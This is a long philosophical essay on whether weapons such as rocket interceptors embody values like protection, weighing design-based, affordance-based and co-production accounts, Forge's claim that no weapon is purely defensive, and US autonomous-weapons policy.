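The third interceptor works well for years, until a crew aims it at soldiers in a trench. This resembles killing someone with a bread knife. The designers did not intend the interceptor for attacks on people, so one crew's misuse does not make it embody killing. It still embodies the protection of lives, because it would protect the town if the crew used it properly. The comparison with the knife makes the interceptor seem slightly more harmless than it is, though, since an interceptor is already a guided missile with a warhead. The design account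 leaves out how easily people can turn a weapon to another use.

The verdict changes if the army adopts the new use, for example by rewriting the manual, adding software for ground targets and training every crew to attack trenches. People have then designed something for attacking soldiers, even if the missile is the same. Van de Poel's later work explains how this can happen.

### How an attacker differs from a flood

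The dike is the most persuasive example of an embodied value, but an air defence differs from it in two ways that matter.

A flood can rise above a dike, but storms do not grow because engineers have raised the wall. Engineers can therefore use records of past floods to decide how high to build it. An attacker, by contrast, can study a defence and respond by firing more rockets at once, buying faster ones or choosing another town. An Iron Dome battery with four full launchers holds 80 interceptors. If the crew fires two at each rocket, it can engage 40 rockets before reloading. An attacker who knows this can fire 60 at once, leaving the battery with no interceptors for the last 20.

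This depends heavily on a qualification in Kroes and van de Poel's definition, that an artefact needs to serve the value only "under appropriate circumstances". The circumstances a dike faces depend mostly on the weather, whereas an opponent helps to choose those an interceptor faces and has a strong incentive to choose ones in which it fails. Engineers can still truthfully claim that their battery protects a town against up to 40 rockets of a certain type. That is a claim about the battery's design, but it is much narrower than the claim that the battery "protects lives", which can become false without any change to the battery.

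The contrast isn't absolute. People may build more houses behind a dike, so that a breach does more damage, and a river dike can push water onto a neighbour's land. An air defence can also move an attack from a defended town to an undefended one. Unlike the river, the attacker is to blame for choosing the second town. But the definition's test is whether using the artefact contributes to safety, and blaming the attacker does not make the second town safer.

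Intercepting a rocket also differs from holding back a flood because it frustrates somebody's plan, and a flood has no interests. That is usually no objection, because people who fire rockets at houses have no right to hit them. But if the same battery is guarding artillery that shells civilians, those civilians have a good reason to want it destroyed. Since the account ties values to reasons, a supporter has to say whose safety the battery embodies. "Safety" alone is enough for the dike but too vague for a weapon, while "the safety of the people in this town" is a defensible answer.

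The analogy therefore supports only the conclusion that designers can build protection for particular people against particular attacks into an interceptor. Whether having the interceptor makes people safer overall depends on how everyone else responds, which designers don't control.

### Klenk's objections

The philosopher Michael Klenk accepts that artefacts can embody values but thinks that Kroes and van de Poel rely too heavily on designers' intentions. He has two groups of objections, one about how anyone could know an artefact's value and the other about how that value could change. Tollon endorses both groups in *Artifacts and affordances* (2021).

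An investigator has to infer the designers' intentions, and the same feature can have many explanations. Klenk's example is a wooden part, which designers might have chosen because wood was cheap, local, pleasant to touch or healthier than the alternatives. An interceptor might have a short range because its designers wanted to keep debris away from people across the border, or because a larger motor cost too much. Design documents can settle such questions, as Klenk accepts, but people may lose them or refuse to release them.

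Secret weapons make this problem worse. Outsiders usually have to rely on official statements, and officials have an interest in calling a weapon a protector of life. Outsiders can still look for features that only one purpose would explain, as Miller recommends, but they need access to the weapon to find them. Militaries also conceal what their weapons can do, so secrecy makes capabilities hard to judge as well as intentions.

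A secret weapon can still embody a value that outsiders cannot identify, so secrecy does not refute the definition. But van de Poel wanted his account to help people assess whether AI systems respect the values in ethical codes, such as the prevention of harm. Only insiders could assess a secret weapon this way, and their claims are often the ones that need checking.

Even insiders may not find one intention that everyone shares. Hundreds of people can work on an air defence, and a minister may want it to protect voters while a general wants it to free troops for an offensive. Klenk asks whose intentions count, especially when they conflict.

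David Pearce, of the Technical University of Madrid, defends intention-based views of artefacts by appealing to collective intentions, which a group has when its members act on a joint plan. This explains an interceptor's function well, since a minister and a general can both sign a specification requiring it to destroy rockets before they reach a town. It explains the value behind that function less well, because people can agree on a specification for different reasons.

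A supporter of the design account could accept that a weapon can embody several values. If the specification reflects both the minister's aim and the general's, and the interceptor serves both, then it embodies both the protection of townspeople and the army's freedom to attack. This seems right, but it is awkward for officials who mention only the protection of townspeople. The two aims can also conflict, for example over whether to place the last battery beside a town or an airfield. In such cases, the people who decide where the battery goes influence its value as much as its designers do.

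Klenk's next objection is about copies. Suppose engineers take apart a captured interceptor designed to protect a town and build an exact replica to protect artillery. On the 2014 account, the two could embody different values because their histories differ, even though they are physically identical. Klenk finds this implausible. The account also implies that an investigator who knows everything about the original designers still doesn't know what the copy embodies.

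His last objection, which he calls "original sin", is that the account fixes an artefact's value when designers create it. The artefact can lose that value if it stops working, but it cannot gain a new one, because nobody can change what its designers intended. Yet people often find new purposes for things. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's remark that GPS "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas". Klenk mentions people who used portable cassette players to listen to sermons.

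Standards of value can change too. The designers of an old air defence system may have thought only about their own citizens and directed debris across the border. If their successors come to believe that safety includes the people living there, they will no longer accept the narrower idea of safety behind the old design. Klenk argues that intentions from decades earlier cannot explain this change in the system's value.

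### Redesign and use plans

To answer the charge that values are fixed, Van de Poel changes what counts as the artefact. He borrows Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's idea that an artefact is a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how people should use the structure to reach a goal. For an air defence system, the plan would include the manual, the training and the instructions on where to place a battery. Two artefacts with the same structure but different use plans can embody different values.

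Houkes and Vermaas describe two ways people depart from the original plan for using an object. In *idiosyncratic use*, people depart from the plan for their own purposes without passing the new use on to others. In *innovative use*, people develop a new plan and communicate it. Van de Poel counts innovative use as redesign, even if nobody changes the hardware. On his account, an army that teaches every crew to fire its interceptors at trenches has redesigned the weapon, while a single crew that does so once is only using it idiosyncratically.

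This is a good answer to the "original sin" objection. It also applies to exported weapons. If one country builds a battery to protect towns and another buys it to protect airfields, the buyer can give the battery a new embodied value through its manual. The buyer cannot avoid responsibility for that value by blaming the original designers.

Use plans also make the case of the copied interceptor less strange. The original and the replica differ because the two armies give their crews different manuals, one with instructions to defend towns and the other with instructions to defend artillery. If the manuals are available, an investigator can discover that difference without knowing anyone's private intentions.

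The objection is harder to answer if a crew, acting without orders, parks the replica beside a town and shoots down a salvo of rockets. The residents have as much reason to want the replica there as they would to want the original. If values correspond to reasons, it is hard to see why the original should embody the value of protecting them and the replica should not.

Kroes and van de Poel would presumably answer that intentions can provide further reasons. People have reason to abhor the Nazi gas chambers, they argue, because designers built them to exterminate Jews. They anticipate the objection that this is a reason to condemn only the designers, and reply that it also applies to the chambers because the chambers could do what the designers wanted. This explains why capacity matters, but it does not clearly explain what the intention adds to the object's own value, since van de Poel rejects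 intended values because designers' intentions supply the wrong kind of reason. Intention may be better understood as a way to decide which of an artefact's many effects to attribute to its design.

Pitt could object to the appeal to use plans in the same way as to Iron Dome's changeable map. Van de Poel can reply that a manual is not enough. No manual could make a bread knife embody protection from rockets, because the knife cannot stop one. On this view, the value depends on the hardware and the plan together. This position is reasonable but weaker than the claim that an interceptor embodies the same value wherever it goes.

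The account also needs a limit on what designers can call proper use. A manufacturer could declare that its interceptor should be used only when nobody is where the debris will fall. The interceptor would never hurt a bystander if used as directed, but no crew under fire could follow the instruction. Kroes and van de Poel admit that designers could "succeed" in embodying a value through such an unrealistic plan, but say this would hardly matter to people who want to realise the value in practice. They urge designers to anticipate how people will really use the product. It would be better to make realistic use part of the definition, so that a plan counts only if trained crews can follow it in the conditions for which the army bought the weapon.

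Van de Poel's extension of the definition to AI systems makes redesign easier still, because these systems have many parts. The parts include ordinary artefacts, people, the rules people follow, "technical norms" (rules that software carries out), and artificial agents, which he defines as autonomous, interactive and able to adapt. Iron Dome probably has no artificial agent in this sense, since it does not learn, but it has all the other parts. Its rule of ignoring rockets heading for open ground is a technical norm.

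Such a system embodies a value if it serves that value because people designed some of its parts to do so. The other parts need not embody the value, and the crew need not share it, so a battery can embody the protection of lives even if one of its officers cares only about the pay. People rarely design a large system from scratch, so van de Poel allows them to embed a value by changing some parts of an existing one. An army could do this with a rule that delayed each launch until the debris would land on empty ground, provided the delay did not let too many rockets through.

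Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that van de Poel's case against neutrality does not depend on the ability to make decisions. An interceptor can embody safety in the same way as a dike, whether it fires by itself or waits for an officer's approval. Autonomy introduces a new risk only if the system can adapt, because it might then stop serving the value its designers gave it.

Van de Poel also describes what people should do when realised and intended values differ. If the design is sound but crews misuse the interceptor, the army can change how they use it. If it misses even when crews use it correctly, engineers have to change the design. If it works as intended but causes unforeseen harm, they may need to add a new value to the specification.

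### Harm that nobody intended

Unforeseen harm is the hardest case for the design account. Van de Poel's example is a recommender system, software that suggests videos or news to its users. Its designers want to serve customers, but it systematically steers them into filter bubbles and so contributes to disrespect and untruth. Because nobody designed it to do this, his definition implies that it does not embody those disvalues, though he concedes that this might seem mistaken.

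He considers dropping the requirement of intention, but thinks the bread knife would then embody killing. Almost any object would embody a long list of values and disvalues, one for each thing somebody might do with it. Instead, he argues that designers who learn of a systematic harm become obliged to redesign the artefact. Until they do, the artefact *fails to embody* a positive value, such as respect, but it does not embody the corresponding disvalue.

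Suppose an air defence works as planned but regularly drops debris on the same poor district. The district happens to lie under the best place to intercept rockets heading for the city centre, and nobody chose it as a target. After the first few incidents, the army studies the pattern and decides to change nothing. On van de Poel's account, the army is now violating an obligation, and the system fails to embody the safety of the people in the district. But it still doesn't embody any disvalue, because the army does not want to hurt them.

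The obligation is real and puts pressure on the right people, but the verdict is too mild as a description of the weapon. It also treats benefits and harms unequally. Van de Poel expects that people will often adopt an artefact's welcome side effect as an aim, and that the artefact will then embody it. They will rarely adopt an unwelcome one. A weapon's embodied values will therefore tend to include its accidental benefits, while its accidental harms will appear only as values it lacks, an imbalance that suits anyone selling weapons.

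Van de Poel chooses between requiring intention and counting every possible misuse, but he could instead drop the requirement of intention for harms and keep the requirement of proper use. The recommender would then embody a disvalue, because it produces filter bubbles even when people use it exactly as its designers planned. A bread knife would not, because it kills nobody when people use it properly. The air defence would embody both the value of protecting the city centre and the disvalue of endangering the district.

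Heyndels reaches a similar result by allowing an artefact's value to come from harmful functions that nobody intended. This change would make the account fairer to the people under the debris, but it would also make it harder to justify requiring that benefits be intended. If a weapon can embody a harm because of what it regularly does in proper use, defenders of the account have to explain why it cannot embody a benefit in the same way. Klenk avoids the problem by dropping the requirement altogether and locating a weapon's values in the actions it makes possible.

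## The view that a weapon's values depend on what it lets people do

Klenk bases his account on affordances, a word the psychologist James Gibson coined for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but is too high for a small child. The designer Don Norman makes the same point about chairs, which afford lifting only to people strong enough to lift them. An affordance therefore depends on the object, the user and the circumstances. It doesn't depend on anyone's plans, since a fallen tree can afford sitting as well as a bench does.

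### How an ability becomes a value

On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to respond to. The value is positive if there is reason to welcome the ability and negative if there is reason to oppose it.

Klenk's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle. Many people feel that there is something worse about an AK-47 than about a sponge, even if both are lying in a cupboard. A supporter of neutrality has trouble explaining this, because nobody has used either object. Klenk explains it by saying that a person who takes out the rifle and decides to kill will probably succeed, while a person with a sponge will not. There is moral reason to oppose giving people that ability, so the rifle embodies a negative value whatever its designers wanted.

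Klenk often says that artefacts make some actions "likelier", meaning that someone who tries the action is more likely to succeed. A rifle raises the chance that someone who tries to kill will succeed, but it need not make its owner want to kill. The relevant comparison is between P(kill | try, rifle) and P(kill | try, no rifle), and the rifle's effect on P(try) is a separate matter. Similarly, an air defence can enable a government to fight a longer war without making it want one.

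A supporter of neutrality might reply that this makes value depend on use, but Klenk answers that it depends only on possible use. An AK-47 on an uninhabited planet could still fire if someone arrived who knew how to shoot it. European explorers stranded in Greenland could not hunt with the local tools because they had never learned the techniques, but the tools were still good for hunting. Likewise, an interceptor still in its launcher makes it possible to destroy a rocket.

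The hardest step is to show that the ability itself has value, and not just the actions that follow from it. If a weapon is worth having only because stopping rockets is good, it has only the instrumental value that supporters of neutrality already accept. Klenk compares affordances with dispositions such as honesty. A person's honesty is valuable even on a day when nobody asks them anything, and Klenk thinks enabling safe behaviour can be valuable in the same way.

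Protection is an example that supports his view. A family living within range of rockets is not safe even if nobody fires them, because safety depends on what would happen if someone did. If safety matters in itself, so does an ability that makes people safe, even in a year without attacks.

The account also covers some cases that are difficult for the design view. An exact copy of an interceptor embodies the same value as the original if the same people can use it in the same conditions. Investigators can learn a lot by testing what a battery does, without knowing what its makers intended, although armies often keep performance secret too.

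Debris that regularly falls on one poor district is a little harder case for this view, because nobody is trying to drop it there and so it may not look like something the battery lets anyone do. But the battery does let a commander protect the city centre at the district's expense, and there is reason to oppose that ability even if there is also reason to welcome it. If the ability is described this way, the harm counts against the weapon, whereas van de Poel's definition does not allow it to count.

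For Klenk, then, a weapon is protective if it lets people prevent harm. As on the design account, anyone who calls a weapon protective has to say whom it protects and from what.

### One battery, four users

Klenk's definition covers anyone who gains an ability from an artefact, including people who never touch it. An interceptor battery near a border town would give different abilities to at least four parties.

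| Who | What the battery lets them do | Reason to welcome it | Reason to oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident | Live and work within range of rockets | Fewer deaths and less fear | The resident may stop going to the shelter |
| A commander | Keep artillery or an airfield working under fire | Soldiers survive attacks | The artillery may be shelling civilians |
| A government | Absorb an attack without heavy losses | Ministers have time to negotiate before hitting back | Ministers are under less pressure to end a war |
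| An attacker | Use up expensive interceptors with cheap rockets | A people resisting an invasion may wear the invader down | The town has less protection against the next attack |

The battery gives the attacker an ability he would not have without it, which is to make the defenders spend more on interceptors than he spends on rockets. This is easy to overlook because nobody buys a battery for that purpose. If a crew fires two Tamirs at each rocket that threatens the town, then at the prices CSIS gives, each of those rockets costs the defenders $80,000 to $100,000. A simple unguided rocket costs far less.

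Some of these abilities compete. If the commander keeps an interceptor for the airfield, the crew cannot use it for the town. The government's ability poses a greater difficulty because it can serve opposite ends. A battery that lets ministers absorb an attack gives them time to negotiate or to continue the war. We would need evidence to know what Iron Dome led governments to do.

Klenk's definition leaves open how to judge an ability that people have reason both to welcome and to oppose. The natural reading, which seems right, is that the battery embodies both a positive and a negative value. To decide whether the battery is good overall, someone would then have to weigh its affordances as well as list them.

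The definition also overlooks the fact that defences mainly take an ability away. Before the battery arrived, the attacker could hit the town at will. Klenk could redescribe the loss of that ability as the defenders' new ability to stop rockets, but this would hide who lost it, which matters when the battery is guarding artillery that shells civilians.

### Weapons that invite their own use

Tollon accepts most of Klenk's account but thinks it treats affordances too much alike. A glass of water affords drinking to anyone but attracts only someone thirsty. A forest path may be a way out of the trees for one walker and the way home for another. Borrowing from the philosopher Roy Dings, Tollon calls an affordance *meaningful* when it connects with a person's history, values and goals, as the path does for the walker going home.

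He also grades affordances by their *force*, from inviting to demanding. An AK-47 and a handgun both afford lethal force, but he thinks the AK-47 does so more demandingly because its designers made it as lethal as possible, while a small handgun might be meant only for self-defence. The example is unconvincing because it relies on the designers' intentions, which the account was supposed to do without, and because it confuses how deadly a weapon is with how strongly it tempts people to use it. A handgun is less powerful, but it is easier to carry and hide, so people may be quicker to use it.

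Defaults illustrate force better. Tollon reports that when British employers began enrolling workers in pensions unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 per cent, though workers could join or stay out under either system. Air defences also have defaults. When the operator does nothing, a battery that needs approval for each launch holds its fire, while one that the operator can only veto shoots. A tired or frightened person with five seconds to decide is likely to go along with the default. Both modes may protect the town equally well, but the veto mode is more dangerous to an airliner that the software has mistaken for a threat.

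Peter-Paul Verbeek makes a stronger claim about what weapons do to their users. In his mediation theory, technologies come between people and the world and help shape both. Miller quotes a 2008 passage in which Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a "potential gunman" and the adversary a potential victim. Verbeek locates agency in the person and the gun together, though he does not deny that people are responsible for shootings.

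Miller replies that the M-16 he carried for about three years of military service, in a non-combat role, felt to him like "a heavy broomstick". Geoffrey Canada, by contrast, felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, and was sure he would eventually pull the trigger. Miller asks whose experience is supposed to reveal the gun's values, and how people who have never carried one could judge. He thinks mediation theory will not persuade anyone whose experience is different, though he does not reject it.

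His reply challenges only half of Verbeek's claim. Verbeek is partly describing how a gun makes its holder feel, and on that point the two men's memories conflict. But he is also describing what the holder can do, and Miller could have shot someone however bored he was with his rifle. The difference between their experiences also fits Tollon's account, because shooting was a meaningful possibility for Canada, who had enemies on the street, but not for Miller, who had a desk job or something like it. There is also some experimental evidence. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have repeatedly reported that the mere sight of a weapon can prime aggressive thoughts and behaviour, although the experiments are weak evidence about people watching a radar screen.

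Mediation may matter more for air defence crews because they rarely see what they are shooting at. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for rescue and military work, describes operators who see a disaster through heat readings, predictions and confidence scores. A display can make a survivor's body heat stand out while reducing uncertain areas to a single number. An air defence crew similarly sees a symbol that the software has already classified. If the software marks the symbol as hostile, the crew sees the pilot as a potential attacker before anyone has decided to fire. On Verbeek's view, a battery that protects a town also influences whom its crew regards as dangerous, so "protective" only partly describes it.

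### Too many values?

Van de Poel warned that if we ignore designers' intentions, even a bread knife would embody killing, because people can kill with it. By the same reasoning, an interceptor would embody attacks on trenches, because people can use it to attack them.

Klenk answers that affordances come in degrees. He mentions a comic film from 2008 in which a murderer uses a spoon and takes years to kill his victim. A spoon affords killing, but so poorly that its negative value is tiny, if it has any. Klenk judges an affordance by how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are.

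This deals with the interceptor in the trench, since few crews could hit soldiers with a missile made for aerial targets, and they would rarely have occasion to try. It works less well for the bread knife, which almost any adult could use to kill someone in an ordinary kitchen. Klenk's supporters can accept that the knife embodies a small disvalue, much smaller than the rifle's. That is less strange than it sounds, since parents keep knives away from toddlers and airlines keep them away from passengers. The objection seems damning mainly because "the knife embodies killing" sounds like a judgment of the whole knife.

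The appeal to normal circumstances is a bigger problem, because it neglects rare but severe outcomes. Governments normally keep nuclear weapons ready without firing them, but the most important fact about such a weapon is what it could do if fired. Most air defence batteries also go most days without firing. Shooting down an airliner would be very unusual, but the assessment should still include it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 300 people amounts to 0.3 expected deaths, as many as a 30 per cent chance of killing one. The assessment therefore has to consider severity as well as normality. It also has to consider influence, because counting only how many people gain an ability would give very little weight to a government's power to prolong a war.

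A moral theory could also pick out the affordances that matter. Under a consequentialist theory, these would be the abilities that most affect how many people live or die, and under a rights-based theory, they would be the ones that let someone violate a right. This would shorten the list, but people with different theories would find different values in the same battery.

Miller's Values-Principle offers another filter. Under this principle, an artifact embodies a value if it has a feature that only a value-laden function would justify. Cutting bread is enough to justify a knife's blade, so the blade is no reason to say that the knife embodies killing. But the principle is only a sufficient condition, so an artifact that doesn't meet it may still embody the value. If Klenk made it a necessary condition, his account would no longer capture unintended harms such as those from debris, which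 it now handles well, because debris has no feature of its own that needs justifying.

The objection therefore does not defeat the affordance account, but it shows that a list of possible actions is not enough to determine a weapon's values. Tests can establish what a battery lets people do and how reliably, but deciding which of those abilities matter takes moral judgement. Van de Poel's account also requires some moral judgement, because someone has to decide which uses of a weapon count as proper.

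### Values that change along with the weapon

A more radical view is that values are what people consider important, and that people keep reinterpreting them, partly because of the technologies they live with. Those technologies change in turn as people argue about them. Scholars who study science and society call this two-way process co-production. People who hold this view reject the question that Klenk and van de Poel both try to answer, because "embedding" suggests that a value is a fixed thing that engineers can put into a machine.

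Tollon describes such a change in the value of courage. Soldiers have usually had to risk their lives to do what they thought was right, so physical and moral courage went together. A drone operator far from the fighting faces almost no physical danger but can still show moral courage by refusing an unlawful order. An American medal for drone operators was to outrank some combat medals, and the public was unsure whether the operators deserved it. People had to rethink courage because the drone had separated its physical and moral forms, even though no engineer had built a new idea of courage into it.

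Air defence could similarly change people's idea of safety. Residents of a town who once felt safe if everyone reached a shelter might come to expect that no rocket will land, and then demand more batteries after a single hit. Longo sees a similar possibility in drone swarms, which do not tire and may make institutions feel they ought to be prepared all the time.

A weapon also changes after it has been designed, so a claim that it is protective can go out of date. Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, criticises philosophers of technology, including Miller and van de Poel, for concentrating on design. Maintenance can preserve a technology's values by keeping it working, but it can also give it values that its designers never intended. An air defence needs new interceptors, software updates and revised maps. If an army stops replacing the interceptors for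 one town, the battery will soon be unable to protect it, even though the design is the same. An update that makes the software quicker to treat an unclear track as hostile might protect the town better but endanger more aircraft.

Supporters of the radical view draw a stronger conclusion from cases like these. Suppose attackers find a way to get rockets past Iron Dome. People who praised the system for defending lives may now think it fails to do so, even though its code has not changed. If the value was in the machine, it is hard to explain how it was lost. Supporters of the radical view conclude that the value was never in the machine, and that people attribute values to the whole arrangement of machines, crews, enemies and bystanders.

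Klenk has a good reply, because on his view a weapon's values depend on its circumstances as well as on the machine. The attackers changed those circumstances, which changed what the battery lets its crew do. The radical view also has trouble explaining how people can be wrong about a weapon's values. Imagine a town where everyone trusts a battery and calls it protective, although its interceptors always miss. If a weapon had only the values people attribute to it, the town would be right. Klenk can say the town is wrong, because the battery does not enable anyone to stop a rocket. Co-production is more convincing as an explanation of how people's standards of safety or courage change than as a replacement for asking whether a weapon meets them.

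Calling a weapon "protective" can affect how people judge it. Longo argues that calling drones "life-saving" can be accurate and still surround them with a "moral halo", so that criticism of the technology looks like criticism of rescuing people. He distinguishes public acceptance of a technology from its legitimacy, which depends on whether its supporters can justify it to everyone it affects, including those who object. For an air defence, the people affected include those who live where the debris falls and those who live where the rockets are launched.

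## Whether any weapon is purely defensive

John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argued in *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) that no weapon is inherently defensive, so engineers cannot excuse their work by calling it defensive research. If he is right, calling an interceptor protective does not show that it only protects, or that nobody could reasonably object to it. He still allowed exceptions then, if an engineer had a strong assurance that people would use the weapon only as a just means in a just cause. His view has since hardened. In a review of Forge's 2019 book, Leveringhaus gives its thesis as the claim that developing weapons is "neither morally permissible nor excusable".

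### From harm to defence

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose a weapon can have. An artefact's *primary purpose* is what its designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure people. A *derivative purpose* depends on the primary one. A guard may stop a robbery just by raising a rifle, but only because the robbers know it can kill them. A *secondary purpose* is accidental, as when soldiers cheer up their barracks by putting a flower in a rifle's barrel.

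Forge holds that harming people, or giving others the means to do so, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. Weapons designers therefore need to justify their work.

Forge classes defence, which seems the obvious justification for weapons, as a derivative purpose. Weapons prevent harm by hurting attackers or threatening to, and whether that counts as defence depends on who is attacking whom. The Soviet Union used T-34 tanks against the German invasion in the Second World War, and later used tanks of the same design to help suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

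Forge thinks no weapon is purely defensive, because even one that only stops attacks can help an aggressor. Invading armies have to protect their troops and supplies. When Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal in October 1973, its anti-aircraft missiles protected the soldiers making the crossing. Although the missiles fired only at aircraft that came to attack those soldiers, they made the offensive possible.

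Forge concludes that anyone who justifies a weapon as defensive must appeal to the historical circumstances in which people use it. Workers who built T-34s during the German invasion could do that, but the tank's designers could not, because other people can copy a design decades later and in other countries. At least ten countries have made Kalashnikov rifles, for example. German death squads shot at least a million people in the Soviet Union, and Forge notes that they used a carbine Paul Mauser had designed in 1898. He does not blame Mauser for those murders, which Mauser could not have foreseen, but he does hold designers responsible for providing a means to kill.

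This argument has a gap. Forge's principle requires good reason to believe that a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. But he rejects weapons design because nobody can know that a weapon will have *only* justified uses, which is a much stricter test. Suppose an anti-aircraft missile saves 1,000 people in one war and later shelters an invading army that kills 200. The missile satisfies Forge's principle but fails the stricter test.

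He could answer that a designer cannot estimate either number, since copies of the missile may still be in service in fifty years. On his view the designer carries the burden of proof, so uncertainty would be enough to condemn the work. But the designer carries that burden only when designing a means to harm, and some defensive systems may not be means to harm.

### Rockets, pilots, signals and armour

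An interceptor that can destroy only unmanned rockets is the hardest case for Forge. It was made to break up rockets, and when it works it does not hurt the people who fired them. They lose a rocket, but they had no right to hit houses with it. Falling debris may injure someone, but that is a side effect of the interceptor, just as road accidents are a side effect of trucks.

The interceptor also discourages attacks without threatening anyone. Robbers back away from a rifle because they fear being shot, but people may stop firing rockets at a defended town simply because the rockets achieve nothing. Political scientists call this second effect deterrence by denial. *Defenses*, a Texas Law Review article on how international law should treat systems that protect civilians, contrasts it with deterrence by punishment, which relies on striking back. Forge's idea that weapons prevent harm through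 their power to cause it describes deterrence by punishment well, but not deterrence by denial.

Forge also claims that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. If he is right, an interceptor of this sort is not a weapon, and his case against weapons research does not apply to it. If it is a weapon, it is a counterexample to his claim. He could point out that its motor and guidance system would help someone build a missile to attack people. That is a good reason to be careful about exporting the design, but it applies to many civilian rockets too.

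Richemond-Barak and Feinberg argue that such interceptors are not weapons. In their analogy, a baseball player throws a ball at another player's head during an argument, and the second player blocks it with a bat. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg deny that this turns the bat into a weapon. They admit that it seems absurd to say that a system that launches missiles is not a weapon. A landmine also releases force when an enemy acts, and the law treats landmines as weapons. But a landmine injures the person who sets it off, whereas an interceptor destroys an object.

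Forge's other claim, that any weapon can aid aggression, still holds here, because a battery that could destroy only rockets might guard an invading army's ammunition. But a field kitchen also helps an invading army, and nobody thinks cooking equipment needs a special moral justification. The possibility of aiding aggression is not a reason to condemn the interceptor unless its primary purpose is also to harm.

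An air defence missile that shoots down a bomber fits Forge's account much better. Its designers know that the crew will probably die, and fear of dying is part of what keeps other pilots away. If the crew is about to bomb a town, that may justify killing them, but the same missile could kill pilots who were defending their own country against an invasion.

Some systems belong to both categories. The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, but engineers modified it before the 1991 Gulf War to hit Iraqi Scud missiles. A crew can use the same battery to destroy an unmanned missile or kill a pilot.

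A signal jammer drowns out the radio link or satellite signal that a drone needs, so the drone may land, wander off or crash. Lundgren and Wood count jamming as a form of attack, and they criticise a rival definition of autonomous weapons for covering only systems that exert physical force. They add that many jamming attacks cover a whole area rather than target a particular machine. This makes the effects hard to confine. A jammer that protects a power station from drones might also cut off an ambulance's radio, and a jammer on an advancing tank could disable drones that the other side is using to defend itself.

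Forge counts a jammer as a weapon only if its designers meant the loss of signal to hurt people, for example by making aircraft crash. Armed forces use the word more broadly because they care about what a device prevents an enemy from doing. Both usages are reasonable, but a jammer that is not a weapon in Forge's sense can still do serious harm.

Armour harms nobody, and Richemond-Barak and Feinberg note that the law does not regard body armour or bunkers as weapons. Yet armour may help an aggressor more than an interceptor does, because it lets soldiers advance under fire. *Defenses* leaves armour out of its analysis partly for this reason. Once a study includes protection for troops, it is hard to separate spending on defence from spending on the power to overwhelm an enemy.

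"Purely defensive" can mean that something hurts nobody when it works as designed, or that it cannot help an aggressor. Armour and rocket interceptors are purely defensive in the first sense. Forge is probably right that no military equipment is purely defensive in the second sense, but neither are ordinary goods such as boots and bread.

### Should engineers refuse?

Galliott agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for the uses they intend and those they could reasonably foresee, but he thinks this responsibility is a reason to stay involved. He argues that people with the skill and money to reduce a danger have a greater duty to do so, and that if careful companies withdraw, less reputable ones will take over the work. Engineers who stay could program a weapon to abort a strike when it recognises the Red Cross symbol, or to avoid hospitals and schools. Galliott adds that a ban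 on autonomous weapons would prevent armies from using them to stop other autonomous weapons.

Forge replies that people who fail to prevent harm are not to blame for it, and that if everyone accepted the ban there would be no such weapons. But a town under rocket fire faces people who have not accepted the ban. His point about blame may show that engineers have no duty to build an interceptor, but he needs to show that they have no right to build one.

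Galliott also objects that Forge's reasoning would rule out technology in general. Cars kill people, and governments respond by regulating designs and drivers, not by forbidding new cars. Forge says that David Resnik made the same objection in a review of one of Forge's books. Forge argues in reply to both that killing is not the purpose of cars and trucks. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, he says, that is a secondary use and the designer is not responsible. This is convincing about trucks, but it also helps the designer of a rocket interceptor, since killing is not the interceptor's purpose either.

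Galliott thinks it can be wrong for designers to refuse work that the public has sanctioned and requires of them. That goes too far, because publics have sanctioned unjust wars. An engineer asked to build something defensive still has to find out what it will defend, because the label can be misleading. Forge points out that Hitler's army invaded other countries under the name Wehrmacht, or "defence force".

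### How governments and the Red Cross draw the line

American policy gives some defensive systems easier treatment. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve it again before the military fields it. A system can skip this review if it meets four conditions:

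- A human operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or that come in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

The exemption clearly covers the Phalanx gun on a warship and a supervised rocket interceptor defending a military base, even if the interceptor's launcher is elsewhere. Defending a town is a less obvious case, because the exemption mentions "installations" and not populated areas. A crewed bomber is also a difficult case, because the exemption does not specify whether equipment with people inside counts as a materiel target.

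A neighbouring clause also exempts supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so the exemption is not limited to protecting lives. Another exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include some jammers. Exempt systems still need realistic testing, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

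The wording of the exemption partly supports Forge, because it applies to systems the military *intends to use* in these ways, not to particular kinds of hardware. If the army decided to use a base's interceptors against troops, they would lose the exemption. But the Department of Defense treats an intended defensive use as a reason for less scrutiny, whereas Forge thinks designers cannot rely on such intentions at all. The lighter review is reasonable when a target is clearly a missile and there are only seconds to stop it. It is riskier when crewed aircraft are nearby, because a system meant for missiles can kill a pilot by mistake.

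These conditions come from the January 2023 text and may have changed. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the update was still pending in July when Noah Tan wrote *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for Just Security. Tan reads the existing policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the 2023 directive requires senior approval for such weapons rather than banning them.

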